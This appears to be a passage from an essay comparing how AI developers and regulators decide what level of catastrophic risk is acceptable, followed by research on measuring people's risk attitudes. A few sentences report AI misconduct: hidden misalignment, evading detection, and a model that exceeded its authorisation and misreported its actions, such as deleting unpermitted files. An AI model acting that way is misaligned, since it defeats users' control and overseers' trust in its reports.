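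Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its headings, it describes severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing harmful aims across many situations) as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for any probability between 0 and 10 percent. On that scale, the phrase would cover both the 0.99 percent threshold for a loss ratio of 100 and the 0.01 percent threshold for a ratio of 10,000. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to say what range it means.

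It also has no rule about which rating is too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the catastrophic risk from automated research. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The same executives had to decide what that change meant, whereas with a published threshold anyone could have checked whether it turned a pass into a fail.

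One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, does contain numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. These numbers measure cost and speed, but not the chance of a catastrophe, which could be large or small at that speed.

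These thresholds have also proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and the company revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July definition, AI that only keeps progress from slowing down doesn't count. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI research assistants, and they kept it at the old pace, they would have doubled the rate compared with no AI but not crossed the threshold. In a November filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for a Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions, but it doesn't automatically stop a release.

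OpenAI's rule looks more like a gate, because the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have brought the risk down. It judges the risk partly by sorting models into three tiers of capability in each of three areas, which are cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. In cyber offence, for instance, a tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that keep small groups from scaling up their attacks, and a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Whether a model has reached a tier is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of harm in these three areas, but it doesn't say what probability would be too high. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and thinks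 that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

OpenAI is more definite about severity, although its two documents differ. In its document for regulators, the bar is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be well above the first bar but below the second. Without a probability, we can't infer much about OpenAI's attitude to risk from either bar. "Material" could describe a 1 in 100 chance of killing 50 people, which is 0.5 expected deaths, or a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is 0.0005.

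Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse the decision. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the process.

Google is the least open about who decides, but it explains more of how it weighs risks against benefits. It automatically accepts the risk of a model that has reached none of its capability levels. If a model has reached one, Google's assessors consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. Google acknowledges that this involves "some level of subjective analysis" and says it aims to balance safety with innovation. For a model that could greatly help cyberattackers, it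 recommends only moderately strong protection against theft, because defenders could adapt and stricter security would slow innovation. Someone who cared less about slower innovation, or was more averse to a large attack, could accept all of Google's facts and still recommend stronger security.

In ordinary risk management, according to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses the risk. The AI companies set some test scores in advance, but these mainly show when a model may have reached a capability threshold. The companies decide whether the risk is acceptable later, when they already have a product they want to sell.

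### Comparison with rivals and existing tools

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already there, so it depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a terrorist attack has a 1 percent chance of happening this year in a world without AI, and your new model alone would raise that to 3 percent. A rival has already released a similar model with poor safeguards, so the chance is already 3 percent, and your release would raise it only to 3.1 percent. If the threshold allows an increase of one percentage point, your model fails when the baseline is a world without AI and passes when the baseline is the world as it is.

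The second comparison is the right one for predicting the effect of a company's own decision if the company can't influence its rival. Holding the model back would reduce the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the rival reasons in the same way, both models stay on the market, and the world faces a 3.1 percent risk that neither company would have been willing to create alone. The argument is also weaker if a company that holds back might persuade others to do the same, or if its estimate of a rival's danger comes from people who want to release the model.

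The baseline matters over time too. If companies always compared a new model with last year's tools, ten releases that each added 0.2 points would look harmless individually but add 2 points together. The fixed baselines in the table prevent this, at least when companies decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under them, a model's help with weapons still counts even if other chatbots now give the same help.

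Rivals' models become relevant at the later stage, when the companies judge the remaining risk. Google's assessors may consider, among other things, the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, and they need no extra approval to do so. Google reasons that a release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. A Google model could therefore trigger the safeguards by failing against a baseline without generative AI, and then need weaker safeguards because of what competitors have released.

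*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, a news report from the time of the 2025 revision of OpenAI's safety framework, highlighted a provision under which the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The *Preparedness Framework* allows this only if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed the rival's release, judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

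If marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Anthropic's commitments for highly capable models, those past the automated-research threshold, also depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If some competitors are close behind and careless, neither commitment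 applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. Anthropic could therefore delay a model one month and release it the next, with the same test results, because a competitor had caught up.

Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That is a serious argument against pausing alone. But a threshold that loosens whenever rivals are careless has a similar problem, because the least careful developer's tolerance for risk then helps determine everyone else's threshold.

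### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of test results. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, at which the company requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

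If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. This is a cautious way to handle uncertainty about capabilities, but nobody can rule out anything completely, so someone at OpenAI still had to decide how much doubt was enough to trigger the rule. The rule also doesn't specify how much risk to accept once the safeguards are in place.

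In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns about whether it stayed within the scope and authorisation it had been given, and whether it accurately told users what it had done. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what staying in scope and authorisation meant. He presumed it meant that a model given a goal should not take every action that might achieve it. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space shouldn't delete files that its user never allowed it to touch.

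Applying the loss-ratio rule to this decision requires knowing how likely the model is to cause serious harm, how large that harm would be, and how much would be lost by waiting. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but observed that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The published tiers don't help much either. For loss of control, they describe abilities such as evading detection, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. They don't limit how often a model may exceed its authorisation.

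The halt is also weak evidence of how cautious OpenAI is in general. If the fault takes only a few weeks to fix, even a company with a high tolerance for risk might wait, because it would lose little.

Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would expect a carmaker to sell. But a carmaker must meet a braking standard that someone else wrote. Barez wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. An outside body would therefore need to check more than whether the retrained model passes.

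### Laws that make the company choose

The European Union's code of practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory must define when a systemic risk is acceptable and justify its definition. The definition uses measurable tiers, based at least partly on capabilities, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must add a safety margin, and it must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable by its own definition. OpenAI defined its tiers in response to the requirement to define acceptable risk.

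The EU makes companies set their own risk limits, but European officials can still overrule them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine providers that don't comply. Officials can challenge a limit they think is too lax, but neither the Act nor the code gives a maximum probability of catastrophe to compare it with.

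California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves more to the company. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition, a version of which OpenAI has adopted, specifies which harms companies must consider but not how improbable those harms must be. A developer that published a lax threshold and followed it would seem to comply.

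*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends this arrangement as a response to poor evidence. AI changes so fast that legislators may entrench a bad rule if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. This is a good argument for not fixing technical tests in a statute. It is less convincing as an argument for letting companies set the acceptable level of risk, since a government can verify that a company's estimate is honest without asking whether the public would accept the risk. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step.

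### American officials with discretion

The federal government has not published a level either, but it has stopped releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

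In these cases, a few officials' attitude to risk decided the outcome. They could stop a release that a company had judged acceptable, and then allow it nineteen days later, without telling anyone what level of risk they would accept. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A company that wanted to meet the government's standard would have had to infer it from earlier decisions.

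Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under these proposals, the regulator would make much of the decision about how dangerous a model must be to be blocked.

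### The British standard for driverless cars

Britain's Parliament took a different approach to driverless cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Act requires the principles to aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them.

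This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. Suppose careful and competent drivers would cause half as many, and a company offers a self-driving car that would cause four. Replacing average drivers with this car would save about one life per billion miles, but the car would fail the standard. Someone who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would allow it on the roads. Parliament's stricter standard could reflect caution about new technology, or a view that deaths caused by a machine are worse than deaths caused by ordinary bad driving.

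The comparison with human drivers is a way of assessing marginal risk, since it judges the new danger against an existing one. But Parliament chose a good driver for the comparison, so the standard doesn't loosen when people drive worse or when a rival manufacturer sells a dangerous car. British courts already use a similar standard to decide whether someone has driven carelessly, so voters know it and most have to meet it themselves.

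Ministers still have a lot to decide. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the safety principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027. Someone has to turn "careful and competent" into tests, and deaths are too rare to be the only measure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car causes fewer than 2.5 deaths per billion miles would take about 1.2 billion miles without a death. Regulators will need to rely on more frequent events, such as minor collisions and near misses, and to judge how well those predict deaths.

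Frontier AI has no equally obvious point of comparison. A careful and competent human could be a reasonable standard for an AI agent that handles someone's files, and OpenAI's concerns about authorisation and honest reporting fit that standard fairly well. That standard is much less useful for a model that might help thousands of strangers with biological weapons, because no human adviser has ever been available to so many people at once.

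## Whether a person's risk attitude can be measured

Any of these rule-makers could try to use the attitude to risk of the people exposed instead of their own. This would be straightforward if each person had a stable level of risk aversion that a test could measure. But economists and psychologists have compared such tests since the 1960s and found that the same person often gets quite different results from different tests.

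### How the tests work

The best-known test of risk attitude in economics is a list of paired lotteries, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Bokern, Linde and colleagues gave the version below to 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (2023). In each row you choose between option A, which pays €80 or €64, and option B, which pays €154 or €4. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from row to row. The last column applies the CRRA formula to the prizes.

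| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | γ of someone indifferent between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | €66 | €19 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | €67 | €34 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | €69 | €49 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | €70 | €64 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 50% | €72 | €79 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | €74 | €94 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | €75 | €109 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | €77 | €124 | 0.97 |
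| 9 | 90% | €78 | €139 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | €80 | €154 | none, as B is always better |

A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and then switches, because B pays more on average from row 5 onwards. Suppose you hold out longer and choose A in the first six rows. Someone is indifferent at row 6 if

0.6 × 80^(1 − γ) + 0.4 × 64^(1 − γ) = 0.6 × 154^(1 − γ) + 0.4 × 4^(1 − γ),

which holds when γ is about 0.41. You chose A in that row, so your γ must be higher. The same equation with the chances from row 7 gives 0.68, and you chose B there, so your γ must be lower. Your switching point therefore puts γ between 0.41 and 0.68. The median Dutch participant chose B in four of the first nine rows, which for someone who switches only once means a γ between 0.15 and 0.41.

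In a quicker test, people choose one lottery from a menu. Holzmeister and Stefan (2021), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, offered students six lotteries, each paying one of two amounts on a coin flip: €9 or €9, €7.50 or €12, €6 or €15, €4.50 or €18, €3 or €21, and €0 or €24. The average payoff rises to €12 at the fifth lottery and is the same for the sixth, which is riskier. Picking the fourth lottery implies a γ between about 0.42 and 0.60, while picking the second implies a γ anywhere between 1 and about 3.

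In a balloon task, you pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns money, but if the balloon bursts you lose what it has earned. Nobody tells you the odds, so stopping early may reflect caution about unknown odds as much as risk aversion. The bomb task removes that problem. There are 100 boxes, each worth €0.50, and one hides a bomb that destroys everything you have collected. If you stop at k boxes, your chance of keeping the money is (100 − k)/100. In *Eliciting risk attitudes*, Crosetto (2025) gives a formula for the best stopping point, which in terms of γ is

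k = 100 × (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

A risk-neutral person collects 50 boxes, and someone with a γ of 0.5 collects 33.

Researchers can also look for the smallest sure amount you would accept in place of a lottery. In Holzmeister and Stefan's study, students chose between a lottery paying €15 or €5 and sure amounts that rose from €5 to €15. The lower the sure amount you would accept, the more risk-averse you are.

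Instead of using lotteries, researchers can ask people to rate their willingness to take risks. The standard survey question covers risks in general, on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing), and variants cover health, money or work. Answering takes a few seconds, but a 4 on this scale doesn't correspond to any particular γ.

The lottery tasks do produce a γ, but they are imprecise in the range where a gate needs precision. The paired list gives the same result for a γ of 2 and a γ of 3, because both lead you to choose A in the first nine rows. The bomb task can't measure a γ of 1 or more, because the formula reaches zero boxes at 1. Yet in Jones's first model, raising γ from 1 to 3 cut the acceptable risk of extinction from 33 to 2 percent.

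### The same people, different answers

Pedroni and colleagues named the problem the risk elicitation puzzle in 2017, after testing 1,507 people with six methods. According to Holzmeister and Stefan's summary of the results, people's choices varied substantially between methods, even after allowing for measurement error and for how good people were with numbers. People also did not consistently follow either expected utility theory or its main rival, prospect theory, in which they judge gains and losses against a reference point.

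Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck the paired list, the menu, the bomb task and the sure-amount task in random order, and paid each student for one task picked at random. They scaled the prizes so that a risk-neutral student would earn about €12 on average from any of the four. The group's estimated γ was 0.39 in the menu, 0.60 in the paired list, 0.63 in the bomb task and 0.84 in the sure-amount task. Only the difference between the paired list and the bomb task was small enough that it could be due to chance.

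They also looked at each student separately. A student's choice in each task implies a range for γ, so they counted how many of the six possible pairs of tasks gave overlapping ranges. The average was 2.8 pairs per student.

To interpret that number, they simulated several kinds of student. Simulated students who chose completely at random had 1.3 overlaps on average. Those with a personal γ that varied somewhat from task to task had clearly more overlaps than the real students. The simulated students who best matched the real ones treated each task as unrelated to the others, drawing each answer from the choices real students had made in that task. The real students were slightly more consistent than that, with correlations between tasks of 0.22 to 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Still, a student's answer in one task was a poor predictor of their answer in another.

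The students seem to have noticed that they took more risk in some tasks than in others. After each task, they rated how risky their choice had been from 1 to 7, and on average they rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had been less risk-averse. Holzmeister and Stefan infer that people deliberately vary how much risk they take, and that calling them inconsistent is a mistake. Students who understood the tasks better or were better with numbers didn't give more stable answers, which counts against simple confusion as the explanation. In an earlier experiment cited by Holzmeister and Stefan, only about 13 percent of participants wanted to change their decision when given the chance.

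But people can notice that they took a bigger risk without having a reason for it. Even if the variation is deliberate, whoever sets a gate still has to decide which task's γ to use.

A study of 198 students is small. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, pooled 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. Some measures were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or inflating a virtual balloon. Others asked people how willing they were to take risks, or how often they did risky things such as drinking.

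Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. The estimated reliability was 0.61 for questions about willingness, 0.60 for questions about frequency and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, so about three quarters of the variation between people in a typical behavioural task is random error. When people repeated a test, their two results also agreed less as the years between them increased, especially for the survey questions.

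Different measures of risk attitude agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17. Questions about willingness to take risks correlated most strongly with one another, at an average of 0.41, compared with 0.20 for behavioural tasks. Correlations between different kinds of measures were about 0.1 or less.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Random error lowers correlations, so people could have a stable risk attitude even if the measures of it correlate weakly. If two tasks measure the same thing but only a quarter of the variation in each is real, their scores will correlate at 0.25. The average correlation among behavioural tasks is 0.20, which isn't far below that. By the same arithmetic, a behavioural task and a willingness question that measured the same thing would correlate at about 0.39, but the observed correlation is 0.1 or less. Random error could therefore explain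 much of the disagreement among the tasks, but not their disagreement with the survey questions.

This is a rough calculation from averages, and Bagaïni and colleagues are more sceptical that noise explains why measures disagree. They find that the measures' reliability accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agree.

Bokern and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They gave people two versions of most tests and used each answer to correct for the error in the other, assuming the errors were independent.

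| Correlation between | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of lottery list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Different survey questions | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| A task with money and a survey question | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

The correction restores support for the idea that lottery lists measure something real that differs from person to person. However, a high correlation only means that the tests rank people in a similar order, and setting a pass-fail threshold requires a specific level of risk tolerance.

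Holzmeister and Stefan illustrate the difference with an imaginary group. Half collect 60 boxes in the bomb task and pick the third lottery from the menu, while the other half collect 70 boxes and pick the fourth. The correlation between the two tasks is 1, but everyone appears risk-seeking in the bomb task (γ of −0.5 or below) and risk-averse in the menu task (γ above 0.4).

Noise is a smaller problem for a gate than for research on individuals, because a rule for millions of people needs something like an average. Many random errors cancel out in a large sample, but differences between methods don't, and careless answers may not either. Someone who answers at random will look bolder with the boxes than with the menu. They will collect 50 boxes on average, like a risk-neutral person, but their average pick from the menu will fall between the third and fourth lotteries, like that of someone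 with a γ of about 0.6.

Crosetto has simulated how each task's design distorts its results. He judges that fixing these distortions helps only "marginally", as does correcting for measurement error. His estimates of γ for men run from −0.13 in the balloon task to 0.57 in the paired list.

Noise can also make stable preferences look unstable. Suppose you prefer a safer lottery to a riskier one but sometimes make mistakes. You might pick the safer one 90 percent of the time when choosing between them but price it higher only 60 percent of the time, because pricing is harder. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, allowed for such mistakes in data from 747 experiments, and 80 to 90 percent of the results were consistent with stable preferences. But that test is weak. When they used data linking each person's choices to that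 person's valuations, and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected stability in about 80 percent of 84 groups of experiments.

### Survey questions and a general factor

Survey questions predict what people do better than lotteries do. Bokern and colleagues compared participants' answers with official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and with what the participants reported about hand-washing and keeping their distance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each survey question was related to at least six of the seven behaviours, while no task with money was related to more than three. For example, 30 percent of participants' households held investments, and they were 11 percentage points more likely to do so when the participant's willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation higher. *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict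 behavior under risk* reports an experiment with another Dutch sample, in which the laboratory measures were related to financial decisions in the laboratory but not to risk-taking outside it.

There may also be a general willingness to take risks, just as there seems to be a general factor in intelligence. In 2017, Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk taking. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that the raw correlations were low, averaging 0.08 to 0.20 within each kind of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 between kinds. Using a statistical model, the researchers nevertheless found a general factor behind these correlations. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that this factor accounted for 61 percent of the variation the model explained. When 109 of the participants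 retook the tests six months later, the factor's reliability was 0.85.

Researchers can probably rank people by their general willingness to take risks, and the ranking holds up fairly well over several months. A regulator could use it to check whether a panel advising on a pass-fail threshold was much more willing to take risks than the public it was meant to represent. But the ranking can't give a value for γ, the coefficient of risk aversion. General willingness to take risks also explains less of the variation in lottery tasks, the tests that do produce a γ.

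### Prudence and temperance

Researchers may also have been measuring too few attitudes to risk. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) add prudence and temperance to risk aversion. A prudent person would rather face an unavoidable gamble when rich than when poor. A temperate person would rather face two unavoidable, independent gambles in different situations than both in the same one. In expected utility theory, risk aversion means that the second derivative of the utility function is negative, prudence that the third is positive, and temperance that the fourth is negative.

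Schneider and Sutter tested 658 German pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18. They first offered each pupil a choice between 70 taler (an experimental currency) for certain and a coin flip for 140 or nothing. The next certain amount was lower if the pupil took the 70 taler and higher if the pupil took the coin flip. They did this for six lotteries to get several points on each pupil's utility curve, then fitted a smooth curve through the points without assuming a formula such as constant relative risk aversion (CRRA).

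Pupils who were one standard deviation more prudent scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on smartphone addiction and 0.14 lower on unhealthy behaviour in general. Risk aversion had no clear relation to either. The survey question about willingness to take risks reflected all three attitudes, which may be why it often predicts behaviour when a lottery measure of risk aversion doesn't.

These results partly support the lottery method, since it can measure something that matters outside the laboratory, although the effects are small and the pupils reported their own behaviour. They also count against describing a person's risk attitude with a single number. In the CRRA formula, γ determines prudence as well as risk aversion, because u‴/u′ = γ(γ + 1)/c². But among the pupils, the correlation between the two was only 0.56, so two people who are equally risk-averse may differ a good deal in prudence.

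Temperance could affect a threshold quite directly. In theory, a temperate person takes on less new risk when they already face other risks. If careless companies had released dangerous systems, such a person would tend to want a stricter threshold for the next system. The AI companies' provisions on marginal risk work in the opposite direction, toward a looser threshold.

### From small prizes to deaths

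Holzmeister and Stefan's four estimates of γ range from 0.39 to 0.84. Suppose a release would raise everyone's consumption by 20 percent if the system is safe and cut it by 80 percent if it isn't. A risk-neutral person would accept a chance of harm of up to 20 percent. The CRRA formula lowers that threshold to about 16 percent at a γ of 0.39 and about 12 percent at 0.84. Changing the elicitation method can therefore lower the threshold by about a quarter. That error is tolerable compared with the disagreements about how likely the harm is.

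The bigger difficulty is that all four estimates of γ are below 1, while economists who study growth mostly use values above 1. At a γ of 2, the threshold in this example is 4 percent. A regulator who put the students' answers from any of the four tests into Jones's scenario with infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

The laboratory values also depend on what the prize is added to. In the worked example, someone who chose A six times had a γ between 0.41 and 0.68, but that calculation treats the prize as all the money they have. If the prize is added to a yearly consumption of €20,000, the same choices imply a γ between roughly 150 and 260. Someone with that consumption and a γ of 150 would refuse a coin flip that could lose them €100, however much they might win. Few people are that cautious about their yearly income, so the choices are probably evidence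 of how people treat small prizes, and not much evidence of how they would treat a transformed economy.

A rule about deaths is even further from what behavioural tasks measure. The tasks that Bagaïni and colleagues collected covered investment, gambling, insurance and work, but not health. People seem to treat financial and health risks differently. When first asked, Bokern and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to take risks at 4.3 for their finances and 3.3 for their health on the scale from 0 to 10.

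Ordali and Rapallini (2026), in *Aging and financial risk-taking*, pooled earlier studies and found that risk aversion about money rises with age in surveys and lotteries. Bostrom, however, expects older people to accept more risk for the chance of a much longer life. If he is right, a threshold based on older people's attitude to financial risk could be stricter than they would want.

Another difference from AI is that people in laboratory lotteries know the odds, whereas a developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe usually doesn't. Crosetto had people choose between a safe option and a risky one while they gradually learned more about the risky one. When they knew the possible outcomes but not the odds, their choices were related to the risks they took in daily life. Once they also knew the odds, the relation was no longer significant. Crosetto warns that the study was probably too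 small to settle the matter.

A regulator can perhaps use the lottery evidence to decide whether a threshold should be stricter or looser than a risk-neutral one. About 72 percent of the students in Holzmeister and Stefan's study were risk-averse in all four tasks, which suggests that a risk-neutral threshold would be too loose for most people. The regulator would do better to ask people about risks to life than to extrapolate from their choices over €12 to find out how much stricter the threshold should be.

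## Preference reversal and whether there is a settled preference to find

The form of a question about risks to life can change the answer. If two fair procedures produce opposite rankings of the same gambles, and most people's answers conflict in the same direction, a large sample won't average out the conflict as it would random error. Psychologists reported this kind of conflict, called preference reversal, in 1971.

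### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost the same:

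safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students chose a bet from each pair and then did other work for about an hour. Afterwards they looked at the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the other bet, whatever their attitude to risk.

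Across six pairs of bets, the students chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83 percent of those cases, they later asked a higher price for the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 to 4. Their ratings for the safe bet averaged about 3.1 whether or not they later reversed, so weak preferences don't explain the reversals.

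No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played for money. The students made each choice three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last one. To encourage honest prices, the researchers drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer at least matched the student's price, the student sold the bet; otherwise, they played it. Under that rule, students did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to them.

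Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the bets to a casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 players gambled their own money. Their results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
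| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, own money, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had chosen that bet. The casino row covers the bets that favoured the player.

The casino players also faced bets that would lose them money on average, and for these the pattern turned round, as the researchers had predicted. In 76 percent of the cases where players had chosen the long shot, they set prices that valued the safe bet more highly, because they would pay a lot to avoid the long shot's large possible loss. This helps to rule out the explanation that players named high prices simply to keep their bets and go on playing. With unfavourable bets, that habit would have made these reversals less likely.

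Economists had reason to hope that preference reversal would go away. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott warned that the data might mean that no optimisation principle lies behind even the simplest choices. They described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", and expected better incentives and stricter controls to remove the effect, or at least greatly weaken it. It persisted, as Loomes and Pogrebna recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2015), and many later experiments have found it too.

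### Slips and rules of thumb

In the first experiment, 42.5 percent of all answers combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and only 3.1 percent did the opposite. If reversals were only slips, the two should have been about equally common, because the students chose each bet about half the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips could explain the difference, using a model with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing, and no combination of values fitted the data. However, the model assumes that people are as likely to misprice in favour of one bet as the other, an assumption that later researchers questioned.

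Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to people using different rules of thumb for pricing bets and choosing between them. When you price an attractive bet, the amount you could win is a natural starting point because it is already in dollars, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. In pricing, you then adjust that amount downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. The safe bet needs only a small adjustment from $4, while the long shot needs a large one from $16, so the long shot ends up overpriced.

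The experiment with buying prices supports this account. Across its 49 pairs, students set higher prices on the long shot when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. Students chose the safe bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34 percent of the time when it had the smaller one, but the possible losses did not affect which bet they priced higher.

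Reversals can be expensive. Suppose you price the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $3, but prefer the safe bet. I sell you the long shot for $8, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3. You are $5 poorer, I own both bets again, and we can repeat the trades.

### Circular preferences or wrong prices

A reversal could still reflect someone's real preferences if those preferences are intransitive, that is, if they run in a circle. You might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $3.50, and $3.50 to the safe bet. Your prices of $8 and $3 would then be accurate, and there would be no single ranking behind them.

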